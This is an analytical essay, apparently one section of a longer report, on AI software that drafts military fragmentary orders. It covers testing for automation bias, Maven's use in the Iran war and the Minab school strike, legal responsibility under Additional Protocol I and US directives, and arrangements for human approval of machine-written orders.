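A low rate of automation bias is not enough, because an officer who rejected every draft would never follow bad advice but would gain nothing from the software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes the aim as telling correct advice from incorrect and acting accordingly. Measuring this requires counting both the bad drafts people accept and the good ones they reject.

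A fair comparison would give the same disrupted plans and raw reports to staffs working by hand, staffs with software and the software alone. The staffs would work at 0200 after a long day, in their own specialities and with their usual tools. Judges would score the final orders without knowing which group produced them, and would weigh errors by their consequences, since leaving a brigade unprotected is worse than misspelling a place name.

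The organisers would plant errors, including missing tasks, only after the software had run well for several days, because a test that begins with a mistake makes everyone more careful. They would also have to record how much checking people did. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A division that chose between them on accuracy alone could end up with a third more work to review.

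Such a test needs a lot of orders, because the failures that matter are rare. Even if 100 orders contained no serious mistakes, the true rate of such mistakes could be as high as about 3%. The 3rd Brigade wrote only three orders in its whole rotation at Fort Polk, so most of the testing would have to happen in classrooms, where many staffs can work through the same recorded situations.

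## What is known from fielded systems and war

Unlike a classroom, war involves an enemy and real losses. The United States has used AI on a large scale in its war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and officials have praised the results. But their praise is mostly for software that finds targets. Public accounts often fail to distinguish this from proposing plans and issuing orders, though success at one task is little evidence of success at the others.

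### Finding targets, proposing plans and issuing orders

At the river, a program that locates the guns that hit South has found a target, and a program that suggests sending both brigades across at North has proposed a plan. The brigades have no order to obey until the operations officer releases FRAGORD 7.

The best-documented system is Palantir's Maven. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) explains where it fits at US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East. When a commander asks for options, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to strike, specialists match weapons to the targets, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. A plans directorate then turns the database into a war plan, and an operations directorate uses the plan to produce air tasking orders. Maven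 generates targets, matches munitions to them and assesses the damage afterwards, which is separate from writing the war plan and the orders.

Maven helps with some planning. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff laying out strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping, which takes minutes instead of hours or days. But planning a strike on a building is a much smaller job than working out what a division should do when it loses a crossing site.

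| System | Finding targets | Proposing plans | Writing orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven | Documented in war | Documented for strikes | Not documented |
| Claude, inside Maven | Accounts conflict | Reported use in simulating battles | Not documented |
| Agent Network | Stated aim | Stated aim | Not mentioned in the announcement |
| 3rd Brigade's tools at Fort Polk | A bot processed intelligence reports | Officers did this by hand | Documented in an exercise |

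Wartime headquarters may be drafting orders with software too, but their drafts would be classified.

### The January strategy and Agent Network

In a memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out a strategy for an "AI-first" force. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, so the project is broad enough to include revising a plan during an operation. Each project had six months to give a first demonstration with its intended users.

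The strategy puts speed first. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a system does not do quite what its users intend. He wants monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy software, how quickly operations run with it, how much people use it and how it affects missions. The measures in the unclassified text do not include a count of plans that turned out to be wrong or unworkable.

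Hegseth also wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. Newer models are usually better, but at that pace a careful test of machine-written orders could be out of date before anyone finished analysing it.

The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* announces the launch of Agent Network. The department's digital and AI office runs the programme with Pacific Command, Southern Command and European Command. Palantir provides the underlying command software, and a smaller company, Lumbra, provides technology for coordinating agents. The agents are to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options "within seconds". The department says the agents will not select or strike targets on their own. Central Command is not involved in the programme as announced,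 so the announcement gives no reason to link Agent Network to the war on Iran.

The announcement also doesn't report a demonstration or any results. It promises testing but gives no figures for how many options the agents produce, how many would work or how often commanders use them. "Options" could mean a choice of weapons for one target or a new plan for a whole force. Most of the announcement is about targeting, so the word probably means something closer to a choice of weapons. Despite their gaps, the Air Force's DASH experiments are better evidence on planning because officials published some scores.

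### Maven in the war on Iran

US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with Maven's help in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, or about one every 86 seconds, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026), Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The number of Maven users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September.

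Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, credited AI tools with helping leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". In Small Wars Journal's *The First AI-Driven War?* (2026), Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, predicts that people will remember this as the first large-scale combat operation "really driven" by AI. Palantir sells the software, but the number of strikes does suggest that Maven greatly speeds up targeting.

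Experience with planning strikes is much weaker evidence about revising plans. Strikes on fixed buildings share aircraft and fuel but otherwise seldom depend on one another, so planners can often add a building to the list without changing the rest. The tasks in a river crossing do depend on one another, and hundreds of people have to learn of any change and act on it. A headquarters could therefore plan 340 strikes a day and still be slow to move one brigade from South to North.

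The war also counts against the stronger versions of the tempo argument. In July, Cooper reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". The war shows that a force can act very fast for months while its opponent remains able to respond, though one war with many causes cannot refute Boyd.

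Stanley said the department is "really good" at tactical uses of AI, but admitted that it does not connect its supply data well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Software that revises plans would need that data, because a new plan for the 2nd Brigade is no use if its fuel is still on the road to South.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's Claude did inside Maven. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that CENTCOM used it to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battle scenarios. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Defense One calls it an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together.

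The more modest descriptions are more convincing, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage before it had any language model. The figure of 1,000 may be the output of the whole system rather than of Claude alone. A US government legal brief, reported in Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, also describes the use of Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran. Of the reported uses, simulating battles comes closest to testing a revised plan, but it is unclear what CENTCOM simulated or whether the results changed any order.

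### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the death toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Egypt Independent gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 children and 14 adults. US officials have told several news organisations that American forces were involved. Cooper has publicly testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting.

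*How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) draws on Bloomberg's investigation to explain what went wrong. The school building had once belonged to the Iranian military compound next door, and US records still listed it as military even though it had been fenced off between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings years before the attack. Some intelligence analysts noticed the changes, but the information never reached the main targeting database.

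Officials had another chance to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried alerts about outdated intelligence. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", officials ignored repeated warnings to recheck the intelligence.

AI's share of the blame is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably human error. Later reports give software a larger role. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Pentagon investigators found that reliance on AI-assisted targeting contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and satellite images. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted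 Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site as a target.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

Most of these statements can be true at once. If the database listed the school as a military building, Maven could have worked as designed and still recommended it as a target, and a person could then have approved the strike. Whether that counts as a software failure depends on whether one expects the software to detect errors in its data.

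The official findings might settle some of this, but the Pentagon had not released them as of 26 November. Investigators submitted their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to Egypt Independent. In May, Cooper said the full investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

Maven may have allowed targeting to move faster than people could check it, as Defense One concludes, but speed can't be the whole explanation. The record had been wrong for about ten years, and slower work had not corrected it. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the administration had also ended a programme in 2025 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. The public evidence doesn't show whether the same staff would have spotted the school if they had worked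 more slowly.

Faster planning with machine-written orders does not make the underlying information newer, and a warning that the data is old does little good if a hurried staff can ignore it.

Suppose the division last flew a drone over North at 2300. If the staff finishes its order by hand at 0240, the picture of North is three hours and 40 minutes old; if software finishes the order at 0201, it is three hours and one minute old. If enemy anti-tank teams had moved in at midnight, both orders would send the brigades into them. The slower staff has 39 more minutes in which somebody might report the teams. The faster staff could use those minutes to fly another drone over North, but only if it doesn't release the order as soon as the draft appears.

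The Yeshiva World reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven system after Minab. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and CENTCOM has tightened its reviews of planned targets. But Maven still can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so someone has to act on what it flags.

Drafting software could show the age of each fact next to the task that depends on it. If one of the most important facts passed a set time limit, the software could also block release of the order until someone checked the fact again or the commander accepted the risk by name. The time limits would have to vary, because a bridge's weight limit may be good for a year, while a report that a riverbank is clear may be useless after an hour.

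### Changes made while an operation is under way

Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026) revealed an earlier case, retold in Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), in which software influenced an operation already in progress. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. Maven's image-recognition software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

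The software found the vehicle, and a person decided what to do about it. Nothing in the account suggests that a program proposed or wrote the order. Even so, a detection during an operation puts pressure on a commander to decide quickly, and the software did not establish who was in the vehicle.

Ukrainian artillery units use the GIS Arta program, which takes a reported target and picks guns that are well placed to fire on it. The program retasks forces during a battle, but usually for one fire mission at a time. The guns are already waiting for targets, so changing their task disrupts very little. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab school strike. The developer was talking about targeting, so the comment is not evidence about revised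 plans.

Israel has used software that comes closer to planning. Bloomberg reported in 2023 on a system called Fire Factory, which assigns approved targets to aircraft and drones, calculates how much ammunition they need and proposes a schedule. A schedule links tasks together, as an operation order does. Revising the schedule would be harder, for example if an airfield closed halfway through, when some aircraft were already in the air and others were loaded for the wrong targets.

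NATO bought a version of Maven for its operational headquarters in 2025. The purchase makes allied staffs more likely to use such tools together, but it does not show whether they use them to amend orders.

Reuters reported in October 2025 that a team at Xi'an Technological University said its system, built on the Chinese language model DeepSeek, had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. The team said human planners would need 48 hours, but that allows about 17 seconds per scenario, or less than six minutes each if 20 planners work in parallel without a break. That may be enough to sort scenarios, but not to plan an operation. This claim and the COA-LLM proposal for coordinating swarms both concern research systems, and neither shows that Chinese forces revise their orders this way.

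### Why war leaves the question open

Even basic facts about fielded systems are secret. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven's algorithms aided is still classified. A Washington Post report on Minab, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), drew on interviews with more than a dozen people, all of whom insisted on anonymity. Machine-written orders would be at least as hard to study, because an outsider would need the old order, the software's draft and the version the headquarters released. Armies have good reasons to keep all three secret, since they reveal how a force fights.

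Even with better access, researchers would lack a fair comparison. Maven supported almost all US strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), so there is no large group of similar strikes that staff planned without it. Shabibi looks at Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. That is a reason to doubt that AI alone makes strikes safer. It is weaker evidence that AI made them more dangerous, because the fighting and the commanders' rules could have changed in the same period.

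The outcome at the river would also be weak evidence of whether the software helped. If software drafts FRAGORD 7 and the division takes the junction by 0930, the order may have been excellent, or the enemy's reserve may have been late. If the attack fails, an order that took longer to write might have failed too. A headquarters would need many similar operations to tell whether the software made a difference, and it is more likely to publicise the successes than the failures.

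Armies could learn more from their own records without publishing them. A headquarters could save each draft and released order, and log when every unit received the change and began carrying it out. Officers could then count the mistakes people corrected, the tasks the software changed for no reason and the units that had to turn around. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

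Network failures would allow a rough comparison of orders written with and without the software, because staffs would have to write some by hand. But enemies jam networks when they attack, so the handwritten orders would tend to come from the worst fighting. Comparing the results without accounting for this would make the software look better than it is.

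## Who is responsible for an order a machine wrote

Good records would show a headquarters who approved a bad order and what information that person had at the time, but not who should take the blame. Suppose the operations officer releases FRAGORD 7 ten seconds after the software drafts it, and the 2nd Brigade loses forty soldiers on the water because nobody noticed that the jamming had ended.

The U.S. Army's *Army Command Policy* (2026), a regulation in force since 15 April, makes commanders "responsible for everything their command does or fails to do". Commanders may delegate authority to subordinates and hold them accountable for how they use it, but they keep overall responsibility. The rule applies whoever or whatever wrote the order, so a general is as responsible for a mistake made by software as for one made by an exhausted major.

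### Orders in the commander's name

Commanders have never read every order that goes out under their names. In the Army's format, the commander's name appears at the end of the order, and a representative who signs instead adds "For the Commander". The U.S. Army regulation also lets staffs send instructions through their own channels as long as the instructions do not vary from the commander's policy and directives. The operations section could therefore tell the engineers which road to take to North, but it could not drop South from the plan on its own authority.

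The same regulation restricts who can hold authority. A commander must be a commissioned or warrant officer, and no civilian except the President may exercise command. Commanders delegate to soldiers, subordinate commanders and members of their staff, a list that does not include software. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy on AI for the armed forces and intelligence agencies, likewise defines the chain of command as a succession of "individuals". A program can draft and even transmit an order, but under these definitions it has no authority of its own, so someone must have let it use the commander's.

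Mission command justifies delegation by trust. A commander lets the 2nd Brigade's colonel decide how to reach North because the colonel understands the purpose of the crossing, has shown competence, and can call back if the order makes no sense. The commander has, at best, test results as grounds for trusting drafting software.

Replacing a human drafter removes some safeguards that existed without anyone designing them. A major can lose a career over a careless order, and so has a reason to check the jamming times again. A major can also explain afterwards why the jamming stayed at 0420. A language model will produce an explanation if asked, but it generates that text after the event, and the explanation may have little to do with how it produced the draft. When a staff writes an order by hand, the artillery officer writes the artillery paragraph and the engineer writes the engineers' tasks,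 so several people who know the subject have read at least their own part before the order goes for approval. When software writes the order, the person who approves it may be the first to read any of it.

The captains at the Modern War Institute call accepting risk, authorising fires and signing orders "nondelegable to machines". They argue that officers are commissioned to carry command responsibility, and do not base the point on any regulation. They want units to write such limits into their standing procedures before a battle. This seems wise, since a tired staff with a finished order on the screen at 0200 is in a poor position to debate what may be delegated.

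### Attacks, precautions and the ten-second approval

Most bad fragmentary orders don't violate the law of war. Sending one's own soldiers across a river without jamming is poor staff work, and an officer who did it through neglect might be charged with dereliction of duty under US military law. The law of war mainly protects civilians, prisoners and the wounded, so it matters most when an order directs an attack. FRAGORD 7 orders an attack in a line that looks harmless: "Artillery: No change. Fire at both sites."

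The main treaty rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, although its law-of-war manual accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Nearly all its NATO allies are parties, including Britain, so a British brigade under an American division would still have to follow the treaty.

Article 57 requires constant care to spare civilians in all military operations. Those who plan or decide on an attack must also

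- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack.

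Suppose a village stands 400 metres from the enemy positions at South. The day before the crossing, the division's lawyer and artillery chief accepted some risk to the village because the shelling would protect a brigade in open boats. At 0200 the brigade stops crossing there. The shelling now only keeps some enemy troops in the wrong place. This is a smaller advantage, so the risk to the village may have become excessive. All the times and grid references in the artillery paragraph are still correct, so comparing the old and new orders would not reveal the problem.

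Article 57 sets no minimum time for an approval, so whether ten seconds is enough depends on what was feasible. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that it took "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. Other states have used similar words. At 0201 the division had almost two hours, and a full check would have taken about six minutes of a company's time, so it is hard to argue that only a ten-second approval was feasible. At 0355, with mines reported on the bank, ten seconds might have been all that was feasible.

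Courts should also judge commanders on what they knew at the time. This rule protects commanders who make an honest judgement that turns out to be wrong. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of unlawfully laying waste to northern Norway. The Soviet pursuit he feared never came, but the judges accepted that the danger had looked real. An officer who read only forty words of FRAGORD 7 did not reach the artillery line, so the rule would not protect them because they made no judgement about the village.

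Responsibility is harder to settle when a commander has organised the headquarters so that orders routinely arrive with ten seconds left. Article 57 covers those who plan attacks as well as those who decide on them, so there is a good argument that what was feasible includes what the staff could have prepared the day before. Courts have not tested that argument on machine-written orders.

### What a commander should have known

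Articles 86 and 87 deal with crimes by subordinates. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress and report them where necessary, and make sure the people under them know their obligations. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and they did not take all feasible measures to stop it.

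Other texts word the test more strictly. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies to a military commander who, given the circumstances at the time, "should have known". The U.S. Army regulation covers war crimes that commanders "know or should have known about" and do nothing to prevent, stop or punish. It lists training, investigation, reporting and corrective action among commanders' duties.

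The difference matters for software that displays warnings. Suppose the screen shows that the last report on the village is 26 hours old, and gunners then shell it unlawfully. An officer who approved the order with that warning on screen had at least some relevant information under Article 86. Without the warning, a prosecutor relying on the Article 86 wording would have a weaker case. A headquarters could therefore seem to reduce its legal exposure by switching warnings off. Under the "should have known" wording, doing so would offer much less protection, because a competent commander should not switch off a useful warning. But reports about the strike on the school in Minab suggest that a warning only helps if someone acts on it.

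Article 87 applies before the ten seconds a commander spends reading an order. If a commander learns on Monday that the software keeps carrying old fire tasks forward without anyone reviewing the targets, the commander ought to change the procedure that day, because a quick read of Tuesday's order is a poor way to prevent a breach.

Both articles are hard to apply to software, though, because they assume that a person commits the breach. A program cannot commit a war crime, and a gunner who fires in good faith at a listed target probably has not committed one. The officer who approved the order would normally answer for giving it, not for failing to control somebody else. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, and international courts have differed over whether recklessness is enough. An officer's ten seconds of carelessness might therefore kill villagers without anyone being guilty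 of a crime.

This can happen with human staffs too, and the state remains responsible in either case. Article 91 of the same protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. Any legal gap therefore concerns individual criminal guilt.

### Whether the autonomous weapons directive applies

The best-known American policy on military autonomy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The earlier version made most proposals for autonomous weapons pass a demanding review by senior officials, and the 2023 version kept that approach. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*,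 written about the earlier version, corrects the common beliefs that the directive banned such weapons and that it required a human in the loop.

Nobody has defined an appropriate level of judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that neither version explained what the phrase meant or who would decide. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. That is reasonable, but it gives an operations officer at 0200 no standard for deciding whether ten seconds of review is enough.

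The directive does not cover a program that only writes orders. It excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", along with cyberspace capabilities and unarmed platforms. At the river, it therefore excludes the drafting software, the cyber action at 0400 and any unarmed drones searching the far bank.

The position becomes less clear if the software sends tasks straight to armed machines. Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets without further human input. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. If an officer picks an enemy battery and the software passes it to an armed drone, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the software picks the battery and the drone attacks it, no operator has selected the target. The software and the drone together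 then do what the definition of an autonomous weapon describes, even if neither would meet it alone.

Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear how the policy classifies AI agents that propose courses of action, and notes that autonomy may come to reside more in a network of connected systems than in any one weapon. The written exclusion seems clear enough for a program whose output goes only to a human reader, but some doubt remains because there may be few steps between the draft and the weapon.

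The 2023 text may not last, because in a memorandum on 5 June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, warned Hegseth in a letter against a rapid revision that shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over the use of force. No report of a new version has appeared.

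The memorandum also called for a policy on AI in national security systems generally, with the same deadline. That policy would be a more natural place for rules on order-writing software than a directive about weapons. The memorandum's own accountability clause gives little help because it keeps commanders responsible "at every level of command" for obligations about free speech, surveillance, privacy and civil liberties, rather than for tactical decisions such as a river crossing.

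*U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". These would include means to intervene or terminate, fail-safe manual control, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. The bill would also set up a collection of reports on failures and near misses. Such reports could be even more useful to staffs using drafting software than to gunners, since most drafting errors will hurt nobody and leave no other trace. The House version was less detailed and deferred more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate text would get through the full Congress.

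*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April, opening the way to a larger role for AI in designating targets.

International statements cover decision support more directly than the American directive, though in general terms. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly affirmed that international law applies throughout the life of military AI, and asked states for their views on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross has long argued that such tools should support human decision-makers and not replace them. NATO's 2021 principles include clear human responsibility. In 2023 the United States launched a political declaration that states should use military AI within a responsible human chain of command and train people to resist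 automation bias.

None of these statements is a binding treaty. They would rule out a headquarters where no human answered for the orders, but they don't help much in deciding whether an officer should spend ten seconds or ten minutes reading an order.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for cases where a machine learns and neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict its behaviour. Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) applied the idea to autonomous weapons. Sparrow argues that a war is just only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes choose badly, the commander could not control what it chose, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. He concludes that armies should not use such a weapon if nobody can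 fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.

An officer with ten seconds to review an order can formally reject it but has little practical ability to judge whether to. In a related example from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones after a particular enemy tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If the swarm then breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would bear command responsibility. An officer who approves a branch plan in the evening, for software to activate at 0200, would be in a similar position.

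A defender of the software can reply that commanders already answer for people whose actions they cannot predict. No general knows what each platoon will do after it crosses a river. Someone who chooses to use a drafting program, like someone who sends an inexperienced lieutenant, takes foreseeable risks and can fairly be held responsible for them.

That reply settles who must answer for the deaths better than it settles who is to blame. When a lieutenant ignores clear orders and shells a village, the lieutenant has done wrong, and the general may have too. When a program does the equivalent, there is no lieutenant to blame. The general still has to explain the deaths and may lose the command, but it is possible that nobody did anything wrong. Whether this is intolerable depends on what one wants from responsibility. An answerable general may be enough for families who want an explanation,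 compensation and a changed procedure, but Sparrow wanted more than that.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) warns that blame can land on a person who had too little control to deserve it. It compares the human operator in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame, which protects the system and those who built it. An operations officer could easily end up in this position, because the officer's name is already on every fragmentary order. An inquiry would also find it much simpler to conclude that the officer approved the order than to explain how the software, the data and the pace of work made a proper check unlikely.

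A fragmentary order usually passes through several headquarters before anybody fires, so people can still question it, and there will nearly always be someone to blame. The more pressing danger for written orders seems to be that an inquiry will blame whoever pressed the button last.

Other writers place responsibility earlier. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that it should be spread along the chain of command, including those who decide where and under what constraints a system operates. The best argument for this view is that responsibility should follow control, and much of the control belongs to the people who chose the model, decided which fields it could change, tested it on old orders and set the alarms. An officer who spends an afternoon on a rule that keeps boats and jamming together will prevent more deaths than the same officer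 will in ten seconds at 0201.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires three senior approvals for most autonomous weapons before formal development and three more before fielding. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or expected enemy countermeasures change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Testing must include adversaries who adapt. The directive has no comparable requirement for software that drafts orders, although a bad order to send a brigade across a river could kill more people than a faulty drone.

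But choosing and testing involve many people. A company trains the model, an office in Washington buys it, a contractor connects it to the division's data and a captain sets the alarms. After a disaster, each of them can blame another, and the general at the river may have had no say in any of those decisions. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, the division may also be fighting with a different program from the one it tested. The White House memorandum helps by barring companies from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval, but an official in Washington can know about an update that the division does not.

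A practical answer is to make someone sign for the software's configuration as well as for the order. Before the division uses a new version, a named officer would record what the staff tested, where the software failed and which tasks it may be used for. An inquiry could then compare what that officer learned over several days with what the officer approving the order could have learned in ten seconds. Both could be responsible, one for choosing the software and the other for approving the order, and blame should depend on the time and information each had. Officers who believe the testing was poor would also need a way to refuse the software without ending their careers.

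### Three ways to release an order

The division can split the work between people and software in several ways. The commander keeps overall responsibility in all of them, so in practice they differ in who looks at an order before units act on it.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What the log needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person approves every order | The commander or operations officer, each time | The draft, the released text, the approver, the warnings shown, the checks made | Too many orders, or an approver nobody can reach |
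| Delegated release within limits | The commander sets limits, and a duty officer releases orders inside them | The limits and who set them, the size and type of each change, the running total | Small changes that do great harm or add up |
| Automatic issue with recall | The commander, by switching it on, and afterwards only an officer who intervenes | When each order left, who was on watch, when they opened it, who acknowledged the order and any recall | The recall comes too late or misses a unit |

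One option is to have the commander approve every order. The software has a draft ready at 0201. Staff officers check it while someone wakes the commander, who approves or changes it at about 0214. This option fits the law and Army doctrine best, because a person with authority has looked at both the new crossing and the shelling of South.

Having a person check and approve every order is practical only if orders are rare. A full check takes twelve and a half minutes, so eight orders a day take 100 minutes. If the software produces an order every half hour, the checks take ten hours a day, and the officer will start to skim long before the workload reaches that level. The log would still show that a person had approved every order, so it should also record what the approver did to check each one, such as opening the jamming schedule. The arrangement also needs a deputy with clear authority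 to act when the commander is asleep, travelling or out of radio contact.

Under release within preset limits, the commander decides in advance which changes may be sent without further approval. This resembles the existing division between execution and adjustment decisions, but a headquarters would have to write the limits precisely enough for a program to apply them.

The obvious limit on what a duty officer may release is the size of the change, and plan distance is one way to measure it. Suppose a major on duty may release any change with a distance of 6 or less. While the general slept, the major could release the plan that leaves behind the 2nd Brigade, half the assault force. The major could not release FRAGORD 7, which sends the brigade across at North, because its distance is 8.

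Limits on the duty officer's authority to approve orders must depend mainly on the type of order. The commander could reserve approval of any order that changes the concept, breaks a commitment to another headquarters, removes a unit's protection, or directs fire at a target whose purpose has changed. A program can check some of these conditions if someone has recorded the commitments, but a person must check others. The model that wrote the draft should not classify it, because the classification determines who approves it. The duty officer should be free to refer any order to the commander but should never approve a reserved one.

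Small changes can also add up. Four orders with a distance of 2 each may rearrange as much as FRAGORD 7 does, without any of them reaching the commander. So the limit should apply to the total distance since the commander last reviewed the plan. It should also expire, because a limit that suited a quiet evening may be wrong once the crossing begins.

If such an order goes wrong, the log is a fairer starting point for an inquiry than a single signature, because the inquiry can use it to tell whether the duty officer misused the authority or the commander set its limits badly.

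Under automatic issue with recall, the software sends its order at 0201, and an officer on watch can withdraw it. Nobody has to approve the order, so one that nobody has read goes out as fast as one that someone has read and agrees with.

The number of headquarters a recall has to reach rises steeply with time. If an order goes to three brigades, each with four battalions of four companies, and each headquarters uses a third of the time left to it, the brigades pass the order on at about 0241 and the battalions at about 0307. A recall has to reach three headquarters at 0230, 15 at 0250, and 63 at 0310. If jamming cuts off one battalion after the order arrives and before the recall does, that battalion will carry out a plan that everyone else has dropped.

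Fire orders are a bad fit for this arrangement because a shell cannot be recalled once it is fired. Under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack should verify the target beforehand. The article's duty to cancel an attack also depends on someone being able to do so. Britain's declaration on ratifying the protocol limits that duty to people with the authority and the practical possibility of stopping the attack. An officer who has 48 drafts a day to watch may have the authority but no practical possibility of stopping an attack.

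Automatic issue makes more sense for instructions that are easy to reverse. At 0201 the software could send the 2nd Brigade an instruction to stay in its assembly area and expect a change. The brigade was not due to move until 0315, so the division would have 74 minutes to withdraw the instruction before it altered anyone's movements. The instruction would still need an exception allowing the brigade's commander to leave without asking if enemy guns fired on the assembly area.

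A division could use all three arrangements in the same night. The hold instruction would go out automatically, and the duty officer would release the engineers' route to North. The commander would wake to two decisions that the software had prepared but could not release: whether to cross at one site, and whether to keep shelling the other.
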